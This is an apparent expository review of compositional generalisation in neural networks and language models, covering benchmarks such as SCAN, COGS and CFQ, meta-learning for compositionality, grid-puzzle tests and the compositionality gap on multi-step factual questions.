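Here p_k is the share of item k in the training data, q_k is its share in the test data, and α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no items in common. The divergence is 1 minus the coefficient. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which gives the training and test distributions equal weight. For compounds, α is usually 0.1. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) explains that whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than whether its frequency there matches its frequency in the test data.

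Suppose the training data contain only the commands "run twice" and "jump left", equally often, and the test data contain only "run left" and "jump twice", equally often. Each of the four words makes up a quarter of the words in both sets, so the atom coefficient is 4 × √(0.25 × 0.25) = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. The two sets have no command in common, so the compound coefficient is 0 and the compound divergence is 1, the highest possible value.

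Now suppose that the training and test sets both contain all four commands. In training, "run twice" and "jump left" make up 40% each and the others 10% each, and in the test set these shares are swapped. The atom divergence is still 0. The compound coefficient is 2 × 0.4^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 2 × 0.1^0.1 × 0.4^0.9, or about 0.23 + 0.70 = 0.93, so the compound divergence is only 0.07. With α at 0.5 it would be 0.2. When α is as low as 0.1, a command counts as nearly familiar once training includes a few examples of it.

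### Four benchmarks and their first scores

Lake and Baroni released SCAN in 2018. It contains all 20,910 commands that a small grammar of thirteen words can produce, each with the actions that carry it out. For "jump opposite left and walk thrice", the correct output is to turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. The random split holds back randomly chosen commands for the test. The length split tests the network on longer sequences of actions than any in training. In the "jump" split, the training set contains "jump" only as a command on its own, but uses the other verbs in many combinations. The test set includes commands such as "jump twice".

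Lake and Baroni tried recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and were then the standard choice for language. According to Hupkes and colleagues, these networks were almost perfect on the random split but did very poorly on the length and "jump" splits. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split requires only weak systematicity. Even with 98% of the commands held back, each test command without an "and" still occurs in the training data eight times on average. They think the length split requires at least quasi-systematicity and the "jump" split is aimed at strong systematicity, though without embedded sentences.

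The "jump" split is a direct counterexample to the argument from tested parts, at least for those networks. They had learnt to carry out "jump" and "run twice", but mostly could not carry out "jump twice". The score alone does not show which premise was false, because the networks may have had no separate part for "twice", or they may have had one that they could not connect to "jump".

COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, tests whether a model can translate English sentences into logical notation. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the output has to state that there was an eating, that a hedgehog did it and that the cake was eaten. In the lexical test cases, a familiar word appears in a new position. For example, "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but an object in the test. In the structural test cases, a familiar kind of phrase appears in a new position. Phrases like "the cake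 on the plate" are always objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but subjects in the test, as in "The cake on the plate burned". The first transformers tested on COGS got 96 to 99% of ordinary test sentences right but only 16 to 35% of the new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026).

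CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), by Keysers and colleagues, tests whether a network can translate questions such as "Who directed Elysium?" into database queries. Its main splits maximise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. Keysers and colleagues tried three standard types of network, and the accuracy of all three fell steeply as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020) describes a follow-up by Furrer and colleagues, who found the same pattern in networks designed for compositional generalisation. Training on a large body of ordinary text beforehand did not remove the pattern either.

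Hupkes and colleagues built PCFG SET for their five tests. Its inputs are instructions for editing strings of letters. For example, "repeat A B C" gives A B C A B C. Instructions can be nested to any depth, and the researchers matched their lengths and depths to those of English sentences. In the productivity test, models train on instructions with up to eight operations and are tested on instructions with at least nine. The language has no idioms or irregular forms, so these can't explain a failure as they might in English. The researchers used PCFG SET to compare a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a transformer.

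### What changed the scores

Some of the early failures had little to do with compositionality. Csordás and colleagues (2021) raised transformers' scores on several of these benchmarks by changing ordinary training settings, such as when to stop training and how the network encodes the position of a word. Zhou and colleagues (2022) and, separately, Drozdov and colleagues (2022) prompted large language models, without further training, to split a command or question into simpler ones and solve those in turn. With this method, the steps are joined in written text rather than within the forward pass. Part of the credit also belongs to the people who wrote the worked examples showing how to split the problem.

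Performance on these benchmarks depends heavily on the training data. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) recounts that transformers became almost perfect on SCAN's "jump" split after Patel and colleagues added more verbs to the dataset, which has four ordinary ones. Moisio and colleagues suspected that structural cases were also hard because the training data had too little variety. COGS has about 400 nouns but only three ways of making a noun phrase: "a cat", "Alice" and "a cat on a mat". If only one kind of phrase behaves in a certain way, the network gets little evidence that it belongs to a larger class.

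The researchers tested this on the COGS case in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear only as objects in training but as subjects in the test. Transformers trained on the original variety of sentences got 1.7% right. The researchers then added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, but never the combination in the test. Adding phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as both subjects and objects raised accuracy to 16.8%. Adding adjectives then raised it to 26.0%, relative clauses to 55.4% and plurals to 69.3%. Finally, adding two invented kinds of noun phrase and some new verb tenses raised it to 92.4%. Adding only more sentences of the original kinds made no difference.

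A second experiment used 120 versions of SCAN that differed in their numbers of verbs, verb phrases and larger structures. Accuracy was about 0 to 3% when there was little variety of the relevant type, and about 60 to 90% when there was a lot. This held for both new words and new structures, which is good evidence that transformers have no special weakness with structure. But too much variety of the wrong type lowered accuracy somewhat. When there were already plenty of verbs, adding 90 kinds of verb phrase lowered accuracy on the new verb from 93% to 76%, probably because each verb then had fewer examples.

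These results also conflict with the claim that compound divergence measures how difficult a test is. Moisio and colleagues kept the test the same and added variety to the training data. This made the training and test data less alike, which raised compound divergence, but accuracy also rose. In CFQ, higher divergence meant that the test required more new combinations, whereas here it meant that the network had more examples to learn from. The formula uses only frequencies, so it cannot distinguish the two cases.

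For a tester, the variation between training runs may be the most worrying result. At the stage where average accuracy on the COGS case was 55.4%, the standard deviation across twelve runs that differed only in their random seeds was 18.2 percentage points. Good results for one network are therefore weak evidence about another trained in the same way on the same data.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two small open language models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with seven billion. They first trained both on each benchmark in the usual way, by having the model imitate correct answers token by token. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several complete answers and training makes the better ones more likely. Across both methods, the models scored 81 to 84%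 on COGS and averaged 79 to 84% on CFQ, but scored only 12 to 23% on SCAN's length split.

Reinforcement learning helped a little in every case. Rewarding the model separately for the right parts and the right structure worked about as well as rewarding it for a correct answer. When the models trained by imitation got a new combination wrong, they often produced a structure they had seen in training. Such an error can look plausible to someone who does not check it against the question.

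Designers can also raise scores by building the structure into the system. Donatelli and Koller (2022), in *Compositionality in Computational Linguistics*, report that a system called LeAR was the first to solve COGS almost perfectly. LeAR uses a neural network to predict a tree for each sentence, then computes the meaning from the bottom of the tree upwards. In such a system, the parts combine by rule because of the design rather than the training. But real text is less tidy than COGS, and even the largest handwritten grammars can analyse only 85% of the sentences in a collection of news text.

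### Unseen maps and longer routes

Few benchmarks test the parts and the whole on the same problem. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tests both using shortest routes. If a shortest route from A to C passes through B, it consists of a shortest route from A to B followed by a shortest route from B to C.

In one experiment, small transformers were trained on grid maps with some of the roads blocked. The networks first saw random walks on all the maps, from which they could learn which points are neighbours. They then learnt to find shortest routes on only one map. In the tests, a network received a start and an end point and had to give the whole route as a series of compass directions, without writing out any reasoning first.

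The networks found more than 90% of shortest routes on maps where they had seen only random walks, as long as the routes were no longer than those in training. This is a success for recombination, since the points and roads were different and only the method carried over. The networks did much worse on longer routes, even on the map where they had learnt to find shortest routes.

One possible explanation is that longer routes offer more chances to go wrong. Tong and colleagues checked this by splitting each long route into two halves, both within the range of lengths used in training, and asking for each half separately.

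| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| A single half correct | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Whole route correct, given that both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

If the two halves of a route fail independently, the chance of getting both right is the square of the chance of getting one right. For the longer routes this is 0.893², or about 80%, almost exactly the rate the researchers found for getting both halves right. A tester who relied on the halves would therefore have expected the networks to get about 80% of the whole routes right, but they got 53%. Even when a network could do both halves, it failed on the whole route about two times in five.

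Tong and colleagues conclude that the networks cannot stably apply what they have learnt over a longer stretch. However, the test of the halves helps the network by supplying the midpoint. On the whole route, the network has to head in the right direction without being given the midpoint, so some of the gap may come from a third skill that neither half tests. In that case, the task premise fails as well as the combination premise, because the whole route takes more than the two skills tested.

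For routes of 30 steps, adding slightly longer examples, about 1% of the training data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding many more short routes helped little, and adding routes of 80 steps made results worse. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from imitation. Letting the network try ten times and keeping the shortest route improved the scores, but they still fell as the routes got longer.

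These networks had to answer immediately, which is not how people use most current models for planning. *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also finds that models struggle with planning problems that have longer solutions if they haven't trained on them, but written reasoning helped greatly. If people will use a model with written reasoning, testers should test it that way and shouldn't assume that the results also apply to direct answers.

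### Models with unknown training data

Researchers outside the company cannot repeat the SCAN experiment on a commercial language model, because they cannot choose its training data. They can instead test the model on words that cannot have been in that data. *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues, 2025) did this with Turkish and Finnish, which build long words out of short meaningful pieces. For example, the Turkish word "evlerimde" ("in my houses") consists of pieces for "house", "plural", "my" and "in". A speaker can attach the same endings to a noun they have just learnt.

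GPT-4, Gemini and the other models tested did better than chance at recognising correct combinations, but they had particular trouble with invented roots, and their performance fell sharply as words became more complex. Humans did much better. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the method still works. If a model handles "evlerimde" but fails when an invented noun replaces "ev", its success with the real word is poor evidence that it can attach the endings to any noun.

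Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* that splitting data into training and test sets no longer measures compositionality well in large models. A combination held out for the test may have appeared in the model's original training data, a problem they call combination leakage.

Xu and colleagues instead show the model every example and ask it to write a program that reproduces them. Each input is a string of four letters, and each letter has two possible values, which makes sixteen inputs. The output is a grid of sixteen cells, and each letter determines four of them. A program that uses this structure needs one rule for each of the eight letter values, linking it to four cells. Each rule counts as five units, one for the letter value and one for each cell, so the program totals 8 × 5 = 40 units. A program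 that lists the sixteen examples totals 16 × 20 = 320, because each example has four letters and sixteen cells. Each wrong output adds another 20 units. Xu and colleagues convert the total into a score from 0, for 320 units or more, to 100, for 40 or fewer.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from January 2025, scored 95.7 when each letter determined a row of the grid. Its score fell to 57.1 for square blocks, 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for cells scattered at random, although every version of the task has the same four independent parts. In the scattered version, its programs averaged only 0.07 errors across the sixteen inputs, but they were 318 units long because the model had in effect copied out the examples. A test that only counted correct outputs for these inputs would have given it nearly full marks. In the row version, by contrast, GPT-4o's programs were short, at about 47 units, but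 wrong on nearly every input.

The method avoids combination leakage, but it measures whether a model can describe the parts of a task, and that description may differ from how the model does the task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had added the numbers a different way. A model could also solve the grid puzzle in its activations and still write a poor program. The scores are evidence about the rules a model can state, but only indirect evidence about the mechanism premise.

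### Tricks, chosen parts and averages

Bastings and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that simple models can do well on SCAN without combining anything in an interesting way, because its outputs have few internal dependencies. In ordinary language, by contrast, the right choice of one word often depends on the others in the same sentence.

A low score can be just as misleading. Wu and colleagues noticed in 2023 that variables in COGS's logical notation are numbered according to word order. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" never came first in training, so the network never had to describe one at the start of its output. When the researchers added filler words such as "um" and moved some phrases to the front, without changing what the sentences meant, accuracy on sentences with such a phrase as the subject rose from 0 to 20.5%. Part of the original failure therefore came from difficulty with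 the notation.

Benchmark designers also decide what counts as a part when they choose how to write the answers. Wu and colleagues added phrases like "a man painting a spaceship" to the training data, as both subjects and objects. With the same English sentences, accuracy on subjects like "the cake on the plate" rose from 0 to 24.7% when the added phrases had their own logical notation, and to 82.7% when they shared the notation for "on" and "in". With the shared notation, "painting" works like another preposition, and the network has already seen phrases of that kind as subjects, so the structural test becomes a lexical one.

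Hupkes and colleagues argue more generally that any model that gets a new input right must have combined things it learnt in training. Researchers want to know whether it used the parts and rules they had in mind. The answer matters to testers because they can test only the parts that somebody has thought of.

The benchmarks don't seem to measure a single ability. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison by Sun and colleagues in which different benchmarks ranked the same approaches differently. In Fu and Liu's results, Llama got 81% on COGS but 12% on SCAN's length split after imitation training, so neither score would help much in predicting the other.

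Averages within a benchmark can hide equally large differences. Moisio and colleagues also worked with SLOG, a successor to COGS that concentrates on new structures. By adding variety to the training data and simplifying the notation, they raised average accuracy from 27.7% to 47.7%. The extra kinds of noun phrase raised accuracy on one case, clauses nested inside one another, from near zero to around 80%, but on subjects that contain a relative clause only from 0 to 1.8%. The average is therefore far too low an estimate for the nested clauses and far too high for the subjects with relative clauses.

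## A network trained to generalise to new combinations

Most of the networks in these benchmarks trained on one fixed language, in which every word kept the same meaning. A network can do well on such data by memorising phrases, but that doesn't help when familiar words appear in new combinations. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training so that memorising phrases would no longer work. They gave a network a series of miniature languages and tested it in each on combinations it had not yet seen in that language. They called the method meta-learning for compositionality, where meta-learning means learning to learn, and presented the result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. This network is a good test of the combination premise because it had practised combining parts far more than an ordinary one.

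### A new language in every episode

Training consisted of 100,000 episodes, each with a randomly generated grammar that translated invented words such as "dax" and "fep" into rows of coloured discs. Four words stood for single colours. Three were function words, which acted on the words beside them, for example by repeating the colour before them three times. The meanings changed between episodes, so "dax" might mean red in one and "repeat twice" in the next.

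In each episode, the network received a query and 14 study examples as a single input, but not the grammar. Each example paired a phrase with the right discs, and the network had to produce the discs for the query. When it made a mistake, the training algorithm adjusted its weights in the usual way. The next episode had a different grammar, so the network could improve in the long run only by finding a general way to work out meanings from examples and combine them.

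Lake and Baroni used a standard transformer with only about 1.4 million weights. They froze these weights before the test, so the network had to infer the test grammar in its activations, using only the study examples in its input. No training grammar matched the test grammar, even with the words and colours swapped, but the training covered the same kinds of rules.

### One query by hand

Lake and Baroni's *Supplementary Information* contains a complete test episode in which "dax" is yellow, "fep" is red, "blicket" is pink and "gazzer" is green. Five of the other ten study examples are enough to work out the function words.

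| Study example | Discs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| blicket wif | pink pink pink | "wif" means "thrice" |
| fep zup dax | red yellow red | "zup" means "surround" |
| blicket kiki fep | red pink | "kiki" means "after" |
| fep zup dax kiki blicket | pink red yellow red | "surround" applies before "after" |
| blicket kiki fep wif | red red red pink | "thrice" applies before "after" |

The last two examples show how to group the words. If "surround" applied to everything on its right, "fep zup dax kiki blicket" would give red, pink, yellow, red.

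"Gazzer" appears only on its own in the study examples but is part of every query, much like "jump" in SCAN. One query is "dax zup gazzer kiki gazzer wif", which means "yellow surround green after green thrice". The part before "after" gives yellow, green, yellow, and the part following it gives three greens. "After" puts these three first, so the answer is green, green, green, yellow, green, yellow. Someone who wrongly applied "surround" to everything on its right would answer with four greens between two yellows.

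### People and the network on the same queries

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, had already given this task to thirty people online. The study examples stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them. The researchers excluded five people who missed attention checks, and discarded answers from any stage whose study examples a participant had failed to learn. In the remaining answers, people also did somewhat worse on combinations, getting 84.3% of queries with one function word right and 76.0% of queries that combined several. Without any exclusions, overall accuracy was 72.0%.

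Lake and Baroni compared these results with answers sampled from the network according to the probabilities it gave them.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that gave one disc for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Share of errors with "after" that kept the original word order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

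The close match in overall accuracy is limited evidence that the network resembles people, because Lake and Baroni trained it to make mistakes. For a fifth of the training queries, they took the target answer from a procedure that imitated typical human errors, and they chose this proportion to match human accuracy. Queries that were harder for the network also tended to be harder for people, with a correlation of 0.79 across the ten queries, and this is better evidence.

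When the network gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one, the best of ten training runs got every query right. The ten runs averaged 92.9%, with a standard deviation of 8.2 percentage points. Lake and Baroni chose the best run by how well it predicted the correct answers to these same queries, so its perfect score overstates what the method usually achieves.

The special training made a difference. Ten transformers of the same design, trained only on the 14 study examples, got none of the queries right. On SCAN's "jump" split, the method cut the error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. But the method got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the structural cases in COGS.

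### How a smaller network finds the answer

In *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) trained a smaller transformer on a similar task. It got 98% of new episodes right. They traced its answers through its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text.

Suppose a study example shows that "A S D" gives the colour of D followed by the colour of A. The network marks the first disc in that answer as coming from the third word, and the second disc as coming from the first word. Given the query "B S A", it then looks up the colour of the third word, followed by the colour of the first. If A is red and B is blue, it answers red, blue. When the researchers swapped the position information for A and B inside the network, the main output head shifted its attention from red to blue, as expected if the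 network works this way. The swap did not completely change the network's answers, because other heads do similar work.

This is good evidence for the mechanism premise, because the same procedure works for any colours. But each query that Tang and colleagues describe applies only one function, so their account does not explain how a network combines "surround", "after" and "thrice" in one query.

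### A hundred other queries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested whether Lake and Baroni's network could handle other queries in the same grammar. They chose a network that had been trained only on correct answers and had a perfect score on the original task. They kept the study examples, used Lake and Baroni's code to generate 100 random query strings, and tried every pairing of words with colours. The network got 51 of the strings right under every pairing, 24 under only some pairings, and 25 under none.

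If the ten original queries had been a random sample of such strings, the chance of all ten coming from the fully solved 51% would have been 0.51¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. They must have been easier than most strings the grammar allows, and half of them use only one function word. The perfect score was therefore a very poor estimate of performance on the whole grammar, even though every word in the new strings was familiar.

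Goodale and Mascarenhas examined the pattern worked through above, "yellow surround green after green thrice", using different words and colours. The network got it right in 46% of 4,320 pairings. In another 24%, its answer matched the result of applying "surround" to everything on its right. The remaining 30% did not fit any way of grouping the words.

Two of the ten original queries have the same form. In one, all three colours are green, so both ways of grouping the words give six greens, and a correct answer is no evidence that the network groups them properly. The other is "green surround red after yellow thrice". Here the two groupings give different answers, and the network answered correctly. It could therefore group the words correctly with some colours but often failed with others.

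The network's accuracy depended heavily even on which colour was held out, meaning that it appeared only on its own in the study examples. The network got the pattern right 62% of the time when this colour was green but only 16% when it was yellow. The training grammars assigned colours at random, so nothing in the task gives yellow a special role.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found similar failures in another of Lake and Baroni's networks. They tested it on the 200 grammars that Lake and Baroni had set aside to monitor training, and an average run got 95.3% of queries right. Apart from the names of words and colours, 179 of these grammars used a set of functions that had already occurred together in training. Yet the network got only 41% right on the worst grammar.

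In that grammar one word means "twice" and another means "thrice", and the network often treated the word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". The only study example that contains the word for "twice" applies "thrice" and then "twice" to a single colour, giving six discs. If both words meant "thrice", there would be nine. Woydt and colleagues point out that the network answers immediately, without checking its guess against the examples, and argue that a reliable learner needs to do so.

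### Repeating an item once, four times or nine times

Goodale and Mascarenhas also changed what "thrice" meant. The functions in the training grammars had always produced between two and eight discs when applied to single colours. When the researchers replaced "thrice" with a function that repeats a colour nine times, the network could not learn it from the study examples. It also failed to learn a function that repeats a colour once, which just leaves the colour unchanged.

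The network may have failed at nine simply because no answer in training had more than eight discs, but that can't explain its failure at one. It failed outside this range even when the query was one of the study examples, so the right answer was already in its input. It had practised copying such answers during training.

Within the range, accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose, consistent with longer functions being rarer in training. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks on different mixtures of functions. One network's training included functions that produce three or five discs but none that produce four, and the network could not reliably repeat a colour four times. A person who had learnt to repeat something three times and five times would have little trouble repeating it four times.

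This failure differs from the one with "surround" because the network had never passed a test of repeating an item four times, so the argument from tested parts gave no reason to expect success. A tester could still wrongly treat "repeat n times" as a single skill and assume that tests with three and five covered four. With "surround", "after" and "thrice", the network could apply each function on its own, but the combination premise failed.

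### The case for the method

People also make mistakes on this task. Nobody has tested them on the 100 new strings, and they might find some of those very hard too, although Goodale and Mascarenhas doubt it. But people can make mistakes because they are tired or distracted, even when they know how to do the task. A network with frozen weights that always gives its most probable answer has no such lapses, so if it gets a string wrong under every pairing of words and colours, it will get it wrong every time it is tested.

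Part of the problem was the order of the study examples. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled them, and accuracy on the pattern with "surround", "after" and "thrice" rose from 46% to 64%. The higher accuracy favours the network, but its sensitivity to order is another weakness, because the order of the examples carries no information about the grammar.

Lake and Baroni say that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, but not otherwise. Within that limit, it can handle new rules. Three of their networks each got over 99% of the answers right when tested on 26 function rules that had never occurred in training. These rules all produced eight discs, which is within the trained range, and the queries applied them only to single colours. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes another network with this kind of training,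 which handled new combinations of colours and animals. Like people, it learnt better when related examples were grouped than when they were mixed.

Broader training might therefore remove many of the failures. Lake and Baroni suggest alternating the ordinary training of a large language model with episodes of this kind. Goodale and Mascarenhas are sceptical, and point out that GPT-4 got only 58% of the original queries right despite its very broad training. That is weak evidence now, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and had no special training for the task. Their own experiments give a stronger reason for caution. When they made functions of every length from two to eight equally common in training, the network struggled to generalise at all. More balanced training does not automatically help, so a tester would have to check each new version.

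### Shapes on a grid

In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to puzzles about shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In each episode, what happens to an object depends on its shape, its colour and whether a particular second object is on the grid. In one episode, for example, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects are mirrored, and objects that share the grid with a grey diagonal grow upwards. Twelve study examples show each change on its own twice and each pair of changes twice, and the query then requires all three changes at once.

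There are five kinds of change (moving, rotating, mirroring, growing and changing colour), which make ten possible sets of three. Mondorf and colleagues trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on eight of these sets and tested it on the other two. It got 78.3% of the test grids exactly right. They repeated the experiment with different divisions of the ten sets, and average accuracy across four divisions was 86.7%. The method therefore works outside invented languages. The first test had 8,546 episodes but only two new sets of changes, so its score is precise for those two sets and is weak evidence of how the network would handle, for example, four changes at once.

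The researchers also tried three large language models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same puzzles.

| Model | Three examples of the full combination | Only single changes and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| Small network trained on the puzzles | 99.9% | 78.3% |

The comparison favours the small network because it was trained on 82,908 episodes of this puzzle and the language models were not. GPT-4o and Gemini usually failed even when the examples showed the full combination, so their low scores in the last column are not evidence of a specific weakness in combining changes. The drop for o3-mini is stronger evidence of such a weakness, because that model could often apply the full combination after seeing examples of it.

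Further training also helped a larger network, an eight-billion-parameter language model that its developers had specialised for grid puzzles. It got 0.7% right at first. After brief training on the study examples from the test episodes, it got 78.2% right, almost the same as the small network.

Mondorf and colleagues then removed some study examples to find out which mattered. Without the single changes, the small network's average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 75.3%. Without the pairs, it fell to 21.0%, and results varied greatly depending on how the data was divided. The network usually needed to have seen changes in pairs, not just one at a time, to combine three of them. A tester who had checked only the single changes would have had little reason to expect it to manage all three together.

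## Two-step questions: knowing each step without reaching the answer

A language model that can correctly say who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married may still give the wrong answer when asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Questions like this are useful for testing the argument from tested parts, because a tester can ask about each step separately, ask the combined question, and compare the answers case by case. Press and colleagues did this in 2022 with the GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models often got both steps right and the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues called the share of such cases the compositionality gap.

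Suppose a model gets both steps right for 200 questions, but gets the combined question right for only 120 of those. The gap is the share it gets wrong, which is 80/200, or 40%. Questions where the model misses a step are excluded, so the gap is the model's error rate in the cases where the argument from tested parts predicts success. The coverage premise is unlikely to be at fault, because the tester has tried the second step on the same item that the first step should produce. A large gap therefore points to a problem with the mechanism, stability or combination premise.

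### The gap in larger models and in reasoning models

Khandelwal and Pavlick's eighteen tasks include factual questions as well as arithmetic. The combined task is to get from x to g(f(x)), where f is the first step and g the second. For example, x might be the book *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, f(x) its author, John Boyne, and g(f(x)) the year of his birth, 1971. Other tasks include translating the opposite of an English word into Spanish and naming the capital of the country that contains a given park.

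The Llama 3 model with three billion weights had a gap of 20% to 100%, depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick also compared how often this model could do all the steps with how often it could do the combination as well. They found no correlation across tasks (r² = 0.00), so the model's success at the steps did not predict which combinations it could manage.

They then tested a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

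| Model | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 72% |
| Llama 3, 405 billion weights | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion weights | 74% |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion weights | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% |
| o4-mini, a reasoning model | 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the one before. The gap was no smaller for the Llama 3 model with 405 billion weights than for the one with 70 billion. Reasoning models, which write out steps before they answer, had smaller gaps than ordinary models of the same generation. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o or o4-mini works, so it is hard to say why o4-mini improved so much on GPT-4o.

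Part of the gap arose because the models had to infer each task from examples, and two operations are harder to infer than one. When the prompt also stated the task, the gap shrank faster as models got larger, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it.

### Longer chains of facts

These models are now one or more generations old. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models in *ImplicitHop*, with written reasoning switched off. They built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and tested each model only on chains in which it knew every fact. They also removed chains that offered an obvious way to skip a step.

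Three large models, DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron, got only 37 to 64% of two-step questions right when they had to recall the facts, and at most 12% of questions with four or more steps. When the prompt stated the facts, all three got every two-step question right and at least 94% of three-step questions, even though the researchers gave every person and place an invented name and mixed in sixteen irrelevant chains of facts.

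Accuracy on short chains can be a misleading guide to accuracy on longer ones. With the facts in the prompt, Kimi answered 99% of three-step questions correctly, 81% with four steps, 58% with five and 29% with six. If each extra step had reduced accuracy by the same proportion as the fourth, Kimi would have scored about 54% at six steps. One likely reason for the steeper fall is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each step depends on the result of the one before.

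Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a list of connections among 50 to 60 points and asked them to name a point a certain number of connections away from a given one. The same three models could almost always name a direct neighbour, but they named a point exactly two connections away only 9 to 40% of the time. This is harder than following a chain of facts, because the model also has to exclude points that are one connection away.

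Models do not automatically learn to combine facts in a prompt, either. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of up to eight billion weights on ordinary text and gave them a very simple test. Each prompt contained three people's birth years and three statements that another person was born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of one of these other people. Guessing among the three years would be right 33% of the time. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text. These were base models, without the further training that companies give a model before release. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning early in training.

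### Reading the intermediate answer from the layers

A model may answer a two-step question correctly with or without computing the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate answer with the logit lens, which ranks the possible output tokens at each layer. They scored the intermediate answer as one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1, and took its highest score across all layers.

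How often the intermediate answer appeared varied sharply between tasks. When the three-billion-weight Llama translated the opposite of an English word into Spanish, the English opposite almost always appeared first. For "bogus", the expected sequence is "authentic" and then "auténtico". But when the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the director almost never appeared. It could answer 1942 for *Cape Fear* without any detectable sign of Martin Scorsese. Across all the tasks, 82% of the scores were either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so in most cases the model seems to have either clearly gone through the intermediate answer or clearly skipped it.

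Khandelwal and Pavlick could largely predict whether a model finds the intermediate answer or goes directly to the final one from its embeddings, the vectors it uses for tokens at its input and output. For each task, they looked for a single vector that could be added to the input's vector to get close to the answer's vector. If adding the same vector to any film's vector gives roughly the vector for its director's birth year, the model has a direct path and does not need to find the director. They fitted this vector on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better it worked, the weaker the trace of the intermediate answer tended to be (r² = 0.65 across tasks). Four other models gave similar results.

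The correlation covers only twelve tasks, because the model got too few combinations right in the other six. It was weaker, at 0.30, when the researchers read the layers with a different technique. A good fit may partly reflect how similar the possible answers are to one another, as birth years probably are. The correlation is still useful evidence that a model's route depends on how it has come to represent the task, and not just on how a tester would describe it.

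To check whether the model uses the intermediate answers it represents, the researchers took an activation from a run in which the model was translating the opposite of one word into German. They inserted it into a run in which the model was translating the opposite of a second word into Spanish. The original Spanish answer fell steeply in the ranking, and the Spanish for the first word's opposite rose somewhat, so the activation must have carried that opposite and the model must have made some use of it. The German answer also rose, so the activation carried other information too.

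### Right answers that do not use the tested step

The mechanism premise can fail even when every answer is right. Suppose a tester checks that a model can name films' directors and give the directors' birth years, and the model then correctly answers questions about the birth years of films' directors. These answers don't confirm that the model combines the two skills. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's experiment, the model got such questions right with no sign that it had identified the director first.

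The direct route is not necessarily worse. Accuracy was only slightly higher on tasks with a stronger trace of the intermediate answer (r² = 0.22), and the intermediate answer often appeared in cases that the model got wrong. But a tester who relies on the parts needs the model to use them to reach the answer, especially if the facts change. Detkov and colleagues describe models that can repeat who has just been elected president, having learned it, and know whom that person married, but fail to name the president's spouse. A model that first found the president and then looked up the spouse would not have this problem.

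Models can also answer a two-step question without combining the two facts, by relying on words that appeared together in their training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" merely because that name often appears near hers. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and questions whose answers a model could easily guess.

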